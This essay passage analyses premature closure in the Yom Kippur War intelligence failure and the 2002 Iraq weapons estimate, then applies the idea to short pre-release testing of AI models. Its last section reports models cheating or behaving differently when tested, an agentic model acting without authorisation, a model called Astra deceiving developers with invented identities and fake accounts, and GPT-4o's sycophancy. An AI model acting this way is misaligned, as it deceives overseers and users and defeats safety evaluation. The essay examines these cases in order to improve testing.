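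Zeira had a principle that encouraged this. He believed that an intelligence chief served the chief of staff best by giving the clearest possible estimate, and he accepted that it could turn out to be a clear mistake. This view has some merit, because a commander has to decide something, and an adviser who hedges every sentence avoids blame but isn't much help. But a commander who hears only the conclusion cannot tell how weak the case for it is, or prepare for it to be wrong. An intelligence chief who holds this view may also make his subordinates keener to settle on an answer.

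In spring 1973 there were signs that Egypt might attack. Zeira and Bandman judged war unlikely, while others took the danger more seriously. No war came, and both men's standing rose. Their success was weaker evidence for their theory than it looked. If war broke out in one month out of fifty, to use an invented figure, someone who forecast peace every month would be right 98% of the time without knowing anything about Egypt.

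On October 5, Aman issued a report listing many signs of war. Near the end, Bandman added a paragraph, numbered 40, in which he acknowledged that the Egyptian deployment on the canal appeared to include signs of an attack, but said that Egypt had probably not changed its view of the balance of forces, so the probability of war was low. His reasoning was circular, because the deployment was itself a reason to think that Egypt's view had changed. By then, five of Aman's six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war certain or highly likely, but the political and military leaders who read the report didn't know that.

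Aman could also have looked for more evidence. It had eavesdropping equipment in Egypt called the "special means of collection", whose details are still secret. The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014) summarises Bar-Joseph's later research on it. One source described battery-operated devices on phone and cable lines outside Cairo that could also pick up conversations in the rooms around the telephones. Egypt obtained one of the devices a few months before the war. According to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, Aman used the rest only intermittently from June, running maintenance tests for a few hours every few weeks, and only Zeira could order them switched on.

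Officers repeatedly asked Zeira to activate the devices after Egypt's exercise began on October 1, but he refused until the morning of the attack. The chief of staff, David Elazar, and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, were reassured because they mistakenly believed that the devices were on and had picked up nothing alarming. Zeira told the official inquiry that the devices had been his insurance in case the analysts were wrong.

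On the last evening, Zeira held back another warning until the next morning. It is hard to say how much the delay mattered, but the reserves needed as much time as possible, and Israeli leaders had expected at least 48 hours' notice.

This was premature closure in the full sense, because more evidence was available and could have changed the decision not to mobilize the reserves. Using the devices carried a real risk of exposing them, but their main purpose was to warn of an attack like this one, so saving them for later made little sense.

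### What the Agranat Commission found

The government set up an inquiry in November 1973 under Shimon Agranat, the chief justice of the Supreme Court. In its first report, the Agranat Commission (1974) gave three reasons for the failure to foresee the war. The first was Aman's "obdurate adherence" to the conception, which the commission considered obsolete by then. The second was Zeira's assurance that he could always give enough warning for an orderly call-up. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise, yet the army had based its defence plans on it. The army had no properly detailed plan for holding off a surprise attack on both fronts with regular forces alone. The third was that Aman explained away the warnings that arrived in the last days before the war.

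The second finding shows a problem with what the army demanded of its intelligence service. The army had asked for certainty, received a promise and stopped preparing for the possibility that the promise would fail. That demand would have been dangerous even with a more open-minded intelligence director.

The commission described Zeira as highly intelligent and very self-confident, with a tendency to make unqualified decisions and act as the final arbiter on intelligence. It also noted that he had been in his post for only a year and had adopted the research department's existing way of thinking. The department's head, Brigadier General Arye Shalev, testified that he had been flexible about the conception and ready to reassess it from time to time. The commission reviewed his documents and remarks and found that his evaluations had never departed from it. His testimony may well have been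 sincere, since people with a raised need for closure tend to feel they have considered enough.

The commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and Elazar from their posts. It cleared Dayan of direct personal responsibility because he had followed his generals' advice, and praised the prime minister, Golda Meir, for ordering full mobilisation on the last morning. Two days after the report came out, the CIA's *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1974) said that it would only partly satisfy the government's critics and that the opposition might accuse the commission of scapegoating the military. Elazar resigned, and the report also led to Meir's resignation and the fall of the government, according to Israel State Archives' *The Demand to Investigate the Yom Kippur War*.

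### Was it a need for closure?

Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski had no measurements of Zeira's or Bandman's need for closure, so they inferred it from testimony given after the war, when everybody knew who had been wrong and many witnesses had their own conduct to defend. The argument may also be circular, because Zeira's refusal to reconsider is both evidence of his personality and the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Records of how he handled unrelated questions before the war would be stronger evidence.

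A later book by Bar-Joseph and the political scientist Rose McDermott, reviewed in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-15* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018), compares the failure of October 6 with a success on October 12, when the Mossad warned that Egypt was preparing a new offensive and Israel had time to get ready. Including a success is better than studying failures alone. But Jeffrey Friedman, one of the reviewers, points out that leaders probably find it easier to dismiss signs of an attack in peacetime than during a war. The improvement may therefore have had little to do with anyone's style of thinking.

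Another reviewer, Joshua Rovner, finds it unclear what evidence would falsify the book's theory. He suggests that "victory fever" may have contributed, since Zeira's earlier reassurances had encouraged him to see himself as guarding against alarmism. This explanation fits the events of spring 1973 and would not require Zeira to have an unusual personality.

Bar-Joseph's best argument that personality explains Zeira's mistake is a comparison with Yoel Ben-Porat, who commanded Aman's signals intelligence unit. Both men had a similar mix of useful and misleading information and reached very different conclusions, so information alone cannot explain the mistake. But they also had different jobs, and Zeira had a reputation for having correctly forecast peace.

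A further difficulty is that Zeira's answer was also the welcome one, because war would be terrible and calling up the reserves would disrupt the country. The Jewish Chronicle reports that he told a colleague military intelligence should "safeguard the nation's nerves". That sounds more like specific closure than a general need for closure.

A general need for closure and a wish for reassurance predict the same behaviour here, because Aman's first answer was also the pleasant one. The predictions would differ if Aman had started the year convinced that war was coming. Someone with a general need for closure should then have clung to the alarming view, while someone who wanted reassurance should have given it up readily. Keren Yarhi-Milo raises a similar problem in the roundtable, and McDermott replies that the mind does not keep such processes separate. McDermott may be right, but the distinction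 affects the remedy. Allowing an assessor to answer "we don't know" helps with a need for closure but does much less for someone hoping for good news.

Neither kind of closure easily explains why Zeira let his superiors believe that the special means were on. Freezing is supposed to be unconscious, but people who mislead a superior usually know they are doing it. Bar-Joseph later wrote that Zeira's conduct was a mystery "not likely to be fully solved". In a more recent book, which INSS's *Sudden Attack* reviews, he argues that warning failures often begin with conscious actions by intelligence chiefs.

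Raz argues in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice* that Zeira's behaviour is explained by his serving Dayan's policy, not by the conception. In his account, Dayan knew the devices were off and wanted Egypt and Syria to strike first, so that a limited defensive war would create a new political situation. This would explain the deception, but it contradicts the usual account, in which Zeira deceived Dayan too, and it requires Dayan to have accepted great danger for an uncertain political gain.

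### Organisation, deception and hindsight

Zeira's opinion mattered so much because no other agency produced a competing national assessment. Intelligence officers in the navy and the northern command thought war was coming, and so did the head of the Mossad, but their views did not change the official estimate. American agencies also considered war unlikely, largely because they relied on Aman, so their apparently independent assessment mostly repeated Aman's.

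The Agranat Commission wanted more than one body to assess intelligence, though it may have been predisposed to that conclusion. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* notes that one member, Yigael Yadin, had co-written a 1963 report recommending that the prime minister hear from several intelligence chiefs, and that he revived the idea on the commission. Aman later created an office to argue against its own conclusions, but Israel was surprised again in October 2023.

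*Towards A New Theory of Intelligence Failure* (2010) attributes closure to the assumptions that circulate within an organisation and the society around it. This helps explain why the conception existed before Zeira's appointment. His personality cannot explain that, though it may have made the belief harder to dislodge.

Egypt also disguised its preparations as an exercise. Zeira later blamed the Mossad's source, Ashraf Marwan, whom he called a double agent. Most intelligence officers reject that claim, since Marwan did warn of the attack. The deception made the troop movements ambiguous, but it does not explain why Aman failed to use the special means, which might have helped resolve the ambiguity.

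Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were, because historians know which reports were true and have paid less attention to similar reports that came to nothing. Robert Jervis admits in the roundtable that he urged others to study successes as well as failures but did not do so himself. A fair test would count how often Aman saw comparable signs in years without a war. Still, five of the six senior analysts had drawn the right conclusion at the time, which makes hindsight a weaker excuse.

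### The second mistake

Ben-Zvi argues that most Israeli leaders foresaw the war and mainly misjudged how well the Arab armies would fight. Dayan became alarmed about Syria in late September, after learning that it had 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries covering the Golan Heights, up from one in January. By October 5 Israel had increased its tanks there from 70 to 188. Ben-Zvi thinks that by that morning every senior leader except Zeira had also accepted that Egypt would attack.

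That last claim is probably overstated. The commission found that neither the high command nor the political leadership expected all-out war until early on October 6. Ben-Zvi also dates the Mossad's decisive warning to early on October 5, while other accounts date it to the following night.

He is more persuasive about the final morning, when Dayan knew that war would begin within hours yet opposed both a pre-emptive air strike and full mobilisation. Dayan wanted the world to see that the Arabs had fired first, and he believed that the regular army and the air force could hold the line in the meantime. Confidence in air power went back at least to April, when the air force commander, Motti Hod, told Elazar that his aircraft could keep any force that crossed the canal busy for 24 hours, according to Israel Hayom's *Not by intelligence failure alone* (2020). Egypt's new anti-aircraft missiles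 made this task much harder.

Israel's leaders thus underestimated both the chance of war and the damage it would do. Expected loss is probability multiplied by damage, so planners who estimate each at half its true value will put the expected loss at a quarter of its true value. A better forecast from Aman would have corrected only the error about the chance of war.

Elazar could have taken precautions without a firm forecast. The commission concluded that he should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week, and a large one by the morning of October 5 at the latest, even if Egypt's and Syria's intentions were still unclear.

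## A short deadline and lost caveats: the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

American intelligence raised a false alarm in 2002, whereas Israeli intelligence had missed a real danger in 1973. US agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They finished the estimate on October 1, about ten days before Congress voted to authorise war. After the invasion in March 2003, investigators found no biological weapons, no substantial stocks of chemical weapons and no sign that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991.

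The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives the fullest account of how the agencies worked. It describes haste, assumptions based on other assumptions, and caveats that were lost before the analysts' judgments reached their readers. The committee's members disagreed about whether policymakers had also pressured the analysts.

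### Nineteen days

On September 9, 2002, Senator Richard Durbin wrote to ask George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, for an estimate, and three more senators sent similar letters over the next eight days. The agencies had never produced an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons, and their last thorough joint assessment dated from December 2000. The committee later concluded that the agencies should have started an estimate without waiting for Congress to ask.

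The official in charge had his instructions by the morning of September 12. He circulated a draft on September 23, met with the agencies' analysts for one day on September 25, and sent out a second draft the next day. The heads of the agencies approved the estimate on October 1, and it went to print the same day. An estimate usually takes three to six months, and even 60 days is considered very fast.

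The agencies had sometimes worked faster. During the Suez crisis of 1956, they drafted and cleared an estimate of Soviet intentions within a few hours of a Soviet threat. In September 2002, the hurry came from the debate in Washington, not from any comparably sudden act by Iraq. The origin of the deadline is unclear. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which manages these estimates, said that the CIA's congressional office and the committee had agreed on the October 1 deadline, but neither had any record of the agreement.

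To save time, the drafters took much of their text from existing papers and skipped the usual review by outside experts. Two government departments already disagreed with the CIA about the main evidence for a nuclear programme, but the vice chairman thought that nobody had a different view and that outside experts would have been an "amen chorus".

### What the agencies already believed

In the late 1990s, the agencies agreed that Iraq still wanted nuclear weapons but did not appear to have restarted its programme. They thought that once it did, it would need five to seven years and foreign help to make enough material for a bomb. In December 2001 they reported signs of "possible preparation" for enriching uranium. In the 2002 estimate, they judged that Iraq had begun rebuilding the programme soon after United Nations inspectors left in December 1998. No intelligence report showed that Saddam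 Hussein had decided to do this. The analysts inferred the decision from his ambitions and the likelihood that he had realised sanctions would continue.

The agencies also changed their judgement on biological weapons. In earlier assessments they had written that Iraq *could* have them, and now they wrote that it did.

The US intelligence agencies had good reasons for suspicion. Iraq had used chemical weapons and repeatedly deceived inspectors, and after the 1991 Gulf War the agencies had discovered that its nuclear programme was much more advanced than they had thought. They had also just faced heavy criticism for missing the September 11 plot. After missing one danger, an agency may sensibly decide to take precautions on weaker evidence, but that decision doesn't make the next danger any more likely to be real.

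A presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman considered the original suspicion reasonable. The problem, according to its *Case Study* (2005), was that the suspicion "hardened into a presumption". Analysts began to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding them. Intelligence collectors made the same assumption. They were instructed to find out where the weapons were and how many Iraq was making, but not whether Iraq had any.

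The Senate Intelligence Committee called this groupthink. It also looks like freezing on an early answer, although neither inquiry tried to measure anyone's need for closure. Either way, the agencies had settled on most of their answer before the senators set a deadline.

### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6, a very strong aluminium alloy. Such tubes can serve as the rotors of gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate the form of uranium that a bomb needs. They can also serve as the bodies of small rockets.

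On April 10, 2001, the CIA reported that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". A day later, the Energy Department, whose laboratories employ many of the government's nuclear specialists, replied that the tubes could be for a centrifuge but were more likely for a conventional weapon. By May it had identified that weapon as an 81-millimetre rocket. Iraq had used similar tubes to make the rocket, and international inspectors had counted more than 66,000 of those tubes at a factory in 1996.

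The CIA thought the new tubes matched a centrifuge that the engineer Gernot Zippe had designed in the 1950s, but the committee's figures show that the match was poor.

| | Tubes Iraq wanted | Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | Closest Zippe rotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm |
| Inner diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm |
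| Alloy | 7075-T6 | 7075-T6 | A different aluminium alloy |

All the agencies agreed that Iraq could modify the tubes for use in a centrifuge. But one Energy Department analyst said that you could also turn a Yugo, a famously bad car, into a Cadillac with enough time and effort. The department estimated that Iraq would need at least 12,000 of these centrifuges to make enough uranium for one weapon a year. In August 2001 it called the centrifuge explanation "credible but unlikely".

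The CIA's other arguments were also weak, because the evidence fitted rockets about as well as centrifuges. Iraq had tried to hide the purchase, but sanctions banned it from importing the tubes for any purpose. The price it had agreed to pay, up to $17.50 a tube, seemed high, but an American manufacturer quoted an Energy Department analyst $19.27 for similar tubes. The best argument was that Iraq had asked for more precise dimensions than a rocket needs. Defence Department rocket engineers thought that inexperienced designers might well do this to be safe, and inspectors later traced the request to an Iraqi order to improve the rocket without redesigning it.

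This is the mistake from the experiment about architects and painters. The Robb-Silberman commission found that analysts asked whether the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge and effectively set aside the evidence that they suited rockets better. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved".

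The CIA sought a second opinion. On September 16, 2002, it gave a team of contractors its own data and analysis, and the next day they reported, without having spoken to the Energy Department about the data, that the tubes were consistent with centrifuges. The agency also commissioned tests in which a tube spun at high speed. Its first report, in January 2003, described five tests, including a successful two-hour run at 90,000 revolutions per minute. A corrected version in May listed 31 tests and said that only one tube had reached that speed without apparent damage, in a run that lasted 65 minutes. Asked why the CIA hadn't consulted the Energy Department, its centrifuge analyst said, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove." The remark closely fits the definition of specific closure, although it comes from one person and concerns tests that mostly took place after the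 estimate.

### How the doubts disappeared

The disagreement over the tubes lasted almost 18 months without reaching everyone who needed to know about it. Between July 2001 and July 2002, the CIA produced at least nine more papers on the tubes. Most went only to senior policymakers, so analysts at other agencies could not read those papers or object to them. Tenet, who briefed the president six days a week, testified that he did not learn of the debate until mid-September 2002.

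When analysts met on September 25, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency supported the centrifuge explanation, while the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected it. The Energy Department still agreed, for other reasons, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, so only the State Department's bureau dissented from that broader conclusion. The bureau wrote that Iraq might have a programme but that the evidence was "inadequate to support such a judgment", and it refused to predict when Iraq could have a bomb.

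The estimate recorded both dissents, but its opening summary, the key judgements, attributed the centrifuge explanation to "most agencies" and called Iraq's attempts to buy the tubes and other equipment "compelling evidence" of a nuclear effort. The majority included two agencies that specialise in collecting signals and images and do not weigh all the evidence, while the four agencies that do were evenly split. A reader who knew this, and knew that the government's nuclear specialists had dissented, would have taken "most agencies" much less seriously.

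The doubts about the tubes did not fade steadily over time. How much of them survived depended on the audience.

| Date | Document or statement | What it conveyed about the doubts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2001 | Energy Department analysis | Rockets are the more likely use |
| September 8, 2002 | Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, on television | No doubts: the tubes are "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs" |
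| October 1, 2002 | Classified estimate | "Compelling evidence", with both departments' dissents |
| October 2002 | One-page summary for the president | Both departments dissent |
| October 4, 2002 | Public white paper | "Some believe" the tubes are for conventional weapons |
| December 2002 | CIA review of Iraq's weapons declaration, titled as a US analysis | No dissents |

The president's summary therefore included more about the disagreement than the public version did. But he also received daily briefs, which the Robb-Silberman commission criticised for being too short to convey doubt and for having headlines that left no room for it. A series of briefs could also look like mounting evidence when they all relied on the same source.

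The public white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), began separately from the estimate. The White House's National Security Council wanted an unclassified paper in May, and officials worked on it intermittently all summer. When they decided it needed a stronger summary, they adapted the key judgements from the estimate. The paper became the unclassified version of the estimate that Durbin had requested so that the public could understand the issue better.

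Some caveats disappeared because of a decision about style. The official in charge did not know whether the paper would name an author, so he told the drafter to avoid the word "we". As a result, the sentence saying that all key aspects of the biological weapons programme were active lost its opening words, "We judge that". The official thought readers would understand that anything under the heading "key judgments" was a judgement. But a 1998 white paper on Iraq had used "we" only once and still expressed doubt, with phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

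Other cuts are harder to explain as changes of style. The estimate's classified *Key Judgments* (2002) included the sentence "We lack specific information on many key aspects" of Iraq's programmes and an admission that the agencies had little specific information about Iraq's chemical stockpile. The public paper omitted both. It also omitted a dissent from the Air Force's intelligence staff, the experts on drones, who doubted that Iraq was building one mainly to spread biological agents. The public paper added a warning that Iraq could use biological weapons "potentially against the U.S. Homeland", which was not in the corresponding classified judgement.

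Officials said they don't name dissenting agencies in public documents because a foreign government could learn which cover story Americans would believe. This is a weak excuse for hiding who disagreed about the tubes, since the white paper mentioned the conventional explanation and Iraq had told inspectors about its rockets six years earlier.

Outsiders could not check the public paper against the original until the White House released excerpts in July 2003, after the invasion. The Australian Parliament's later appendix, *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, underlines the words that the public version left out. As late as June 2004, only 14 of the 93 pages the CIA released contained any text, according to the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that requests government records.

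### What haste explains

Several analysts told the committee that the schedule had damaged the estimate. An Energy Department analyst said that "lots of good scientific debate did not occur". A State Department analyst disagreed with the judgement about the drone but had not joined the Air Force's dissent, and he said this was probably because the process moved so fast. In the rush, someone put the State Department's objection to a claim about African uranium in the section on aluminium tubes.

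CIA weapons analysts regretted the flat statement that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons. They would have preferred "we judge" or "we assess". Their more careful wording appeared in the body of the document, but many readers stop at the key judgements. Anthropic's system card had a similar mismatch, though in the cautious direction.

Most of the analysts thought that more time would not have changed their main conclusions, and the committee agreed that haste had not caused the fundamental flaws. People are bad at judging what they would have concluded in other circumstances, but the dispute over the tubes supports the analysts' view, because the CIA and the Energy Department had already had almost a year and a half to settle it. Another month of the same process would probably have improved the wording without changing the conclusion. It might have helped more to have outside rocket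 engineers and centrifuge specialists spend that month examining all the evidence together.

### Assumptions stacked on assumptions

The committee used the word "layering" for building one judgement on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. In its clearest example, analysts treated the presence of a certain kind of tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. From this they inferred that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They then relied largely on that inference to judge that Iraq was producing chemical agents again and had stockpiled up to 500 tonnes, much of it added in the past year.

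The uncertainty grows with each inference. As an illustration, if each of these three inferences had a 70% chance of being right given the one before, the last would have only about a 34% chance unless separate evidence supported it. A reader who sees only the last inference may well think it is 70% likely.

The judgement about biological weapons rested mainly on the word of an Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, who claimed to have worked on mobile factories for making biological agents. American intelligence officers had no direct access to him, and he had invented the story. In December 2000 the agencies told readers that the claim came from "a single source", but by October 2002 they were presenting the whole programme as active and mostly larger than before the Gulf War. Serious doubts about Curveball emerged before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the United Nations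 in February 2003, but nobody told Powell, who was trying to remove doubtful claims from the speech.

The agencies already knew how to separate the likelihood of a claim from the quality of the evidence for it. In a December 2001 paper, they put the chance that Iraq's weapons programme included smallpox at 40 to 60% and rated the supporting information as "poor". The 2002 estimate also had confidence ratings, but these were high for chemical and biological weapons and could not correct for analysts' misjudgement of their own evidence. Later reforms set stricter standards for such ratings and required agencies to consider alternative explanations.

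### Whether policymakers applied pressure

The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Vice President Dick Cheney visited the CIA five to eight times from September 2001 to February 2003, but analysts who took part said he asked questions and listened. The Robb-Silberman commission also found no evidence of political pressure, and reported that every analyst it asked denied distorting a judgement because of it.

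Three Democratic senators on the committee, including Durbin, argued that it had defined pressure too narrowly. Senior officials had already said publicly that Iraq had the weapons, which gave analysts an obvious reason to conform. The senators cited the CIA's ombudsman, who had not seen such "hammering" on intelligence in a 32-year career. They also cited Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of central intelligence, who had described "significant pressure" to find links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, replied that Kerr had told its staff he meant ordinary questioning. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) held that the shift between earlier assessments and the 2002 estimate suggests undue influence but does not prove it.

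The timing suggests that pressure was not the original cause. The CIA reached its view of the tubes in April 2001, before the September 11 attacks, and the agencies had raised their assessment of biological weapons in 2000, under the previous president. The complaints about repeated questioning mostly concerned al-Qaeda, a subject on which the CIA largely kept to its cautious view. If pressure had been the main cause, the worst errors should have been on the subject where it was heaviest.

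Pressure may still have discouraged analysts from reconsidering their conclusions. Asking them whether anyone had pushed them was a limited test. Roberts acknowledged that some might not speak freely with representatives of their own agencies in the room, and the question would also miss an analyst who never reopened an issue because everyone above seemed to know the answer. After inspectors returned in November 2002, they found no biological weapons work at one suspect site and supported Iraq's explanation of the tubes. Many analysts dismissed these findings, and the CIA suggested that Iraq was fooling the inspectors. The presumption alone could explain this, but so could a wish not to contradict the White House just before a war.

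### The same losses in Britain

Britain published its own dossier on Iraq's weapons on September 24, 2002. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The dossier also claimed that Iraq could use such weapons within 45 minutes, and President George W. Bush repeated this claim in a radio address four days later, attributing it to the British government. In 2004, a review led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported that the dossier had left out the intelligence committee's warnings about how little evidence there was. The review also criticised the dossier for not explaining that the 45-minute claim probably referred to short-range battlefield weapons.

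Butler found no deliberate distortion, but he thought that writing a document to support government policy had strained the intelligence committee's neutrality. This is a subtler pressure than an order to change a judgement. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry reported in 2016 that Blair's office had not improperly influenced the dossier's text, but that the government had presented its judgements with unjustified certainty. The inquiry said the intelligence committee should have told Blair that the evidence did not put the matter beyond doubt. It also found that officials had never examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had any such weapons.

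### Jervis's reply

The political scientist Robert Jervis, who led a small team that studied the failure, argued that sound analysis would probably still have concluded that Iraq had such weapons, but with less certainty. Iraq's history made this the most plausible explanation for its behaviour, and intelligence services in other countries believed it too. Jervis accepted that the agencies had made serious mistakes, but he disagreed with the impression the inquiries can give that competent analysts would have got the right answer.

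Jervis had close ties to the CIA and chaired its panel on declassifying historical records, but the Robb-Silberman commission nearly agreed with him. It noted that only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew of some of the decisions to abandon the weapons, and it did not blame the agencies for failing to discover this. It said they should have been "less wrong" and, more importantly, more candid about what they did not know.

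Jervis's argument is stronger for chemical and biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because parts of the government had reached better conclusions on the nuclear questions. The Energy Department had correctly identified the purpose of the tubes by May 2001, and the State Department's bureau had judged the wider nuclear case inadequate.

For the rest, the avoidable error was overstated confidence, and it mattered because it determined how much later evidence could change anyone's mind. Suppose that inspectors search for several months and find nothing, and that there would be a 30% chance of this even if Iraq had the weapons. These numbers are also invented. An analyst who was 70% sure beforehand should now be about 41% sure:

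(0.70 × 0.30) / (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 1) = 0.21 / 0.51 ≈ 41%

After a failed search, an analyst who started at 95% should still be about 85% sure that Iraq has weapons. A third analyst, who also started at 95% but expects Iraq to hide everything perfectly, will stay at 95%, because the search would be equally likely to fail whether or not the weapons exist. This analyst has no reason to let the inspectors continue, while the first has good reason to. Overconfidence can therefore cause premature closure even when the conclusion is reasonable on the evidence so far.

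An estimate that admitted more uncertainty might not have prevented the war. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* summarises Jervis's view that presidents want clear answers partly to win public support and partly to sleep at night. The day before Powell's speech, a CIA official wrote to a colleague who doubted a source, saying that "this war's going to happen regardless" of what the source had said. Members of Congress and the public were less committed to war than the White House, so an honest account of the uncertainty could have made more difference to them. But Congress had only days to read the estimate, and the public received the version with the fewest caveats.

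## Release dates and the time allowed for testing AI models

American intelligence agencies wrote their estimate of Iraq's weapons in 19 days, and outside testers often have less time than that with a new AI model. An AI developer sets its own release date and can move it, so a testing period that is too short is largely the developer's choice. But the developer can lose customers by releasing later, particularly if a rival has a new model ready.

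### How long testers get

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter. It also reported that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI was spending less time reducing risks, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, the newspaper reported that OpenAI allowed six months of testing for GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework.

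*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing times that developers and outside testers have disclosed. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The outside testers include METR, which studies how well models work without human help, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time before release |
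|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various experts | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks (sources differ) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
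| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These figures don't show a steady decline. METR had more than three times as long with GPT-5 as with o1-preview, and GPT-5 came out four months after the Financial Times report. The British institute had less time with the later of two Anthropic models released less than three months apart. The six months for GPT-4 may not be comparable with the other figures, because OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before that launch but did not state how long each of them had access. Many developers disclose no testing times, and a company's own staff can test for longer than outsiders.

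In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to test models. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give this access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks the short testing periods and limited access result from that dependence. The dependence gives testers a reason to accept so little time without complaint, but it doesn't prove that anyone has softened a finding.

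### What testers miss

The effect of shortening a test period is easiest to calculate for rare failures. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in one out of every 1,000 long tasks, and a tester can run 100 of these tasks a day. The chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once in *n* tasks is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Working days | Tasks | Chance of seeing the misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 26% |
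| 5 | 500 | 39% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 86% |
| 40 | 4,000 | 98% |

A tester with three days would probably miss a problem that a tester with 20 days would probably find. Another 20 days would raise the chance of finding it by only 12 percentage points. Limiting the tester to 15 tasks a day would make 20 days no better than three days at full speed.

This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Chan warns that models increasingly cheat in tests and can detect when they are being evaluated. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, running the same test for more days achieves very little.

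Testers may also need time to invent a new test. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models for outside developers, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, 12 days before the launch, and had less time than that for testing. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. This was a good way to avoid premature closure, but outside testers cannot make a developer wait until they have an answer, and Anthropic released the model on schedule.

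Some failures appear only when people use a model for real work. After safety failures, OpenAI paused internal use of a model that could work for long periods on open-ended tasks. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that a limited, monitored internal rollout had revealed behaviour that the company's existing tests missed. Another month of those tests might not have found the problem. The model's persistence made it useful but also gave it more opportunities to do things that users had not authorised. OpenAI added new evaluations before restoring limited access in July 2026.

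Other results become public only after the launch. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, after extra safety testing that Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported in August. On September 28 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes how Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. The institute may have warned OpenAI earlier, but the public did not get this information until more than three weeks after OpenAI published the system card.

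### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some users complained that it endorsed harmful ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes how the update passed review. The company's automated tests generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users, the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. It launched the update because users had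 responded well, and later admitted that "this was the wrong call", according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the measurements over the testers' impressions.

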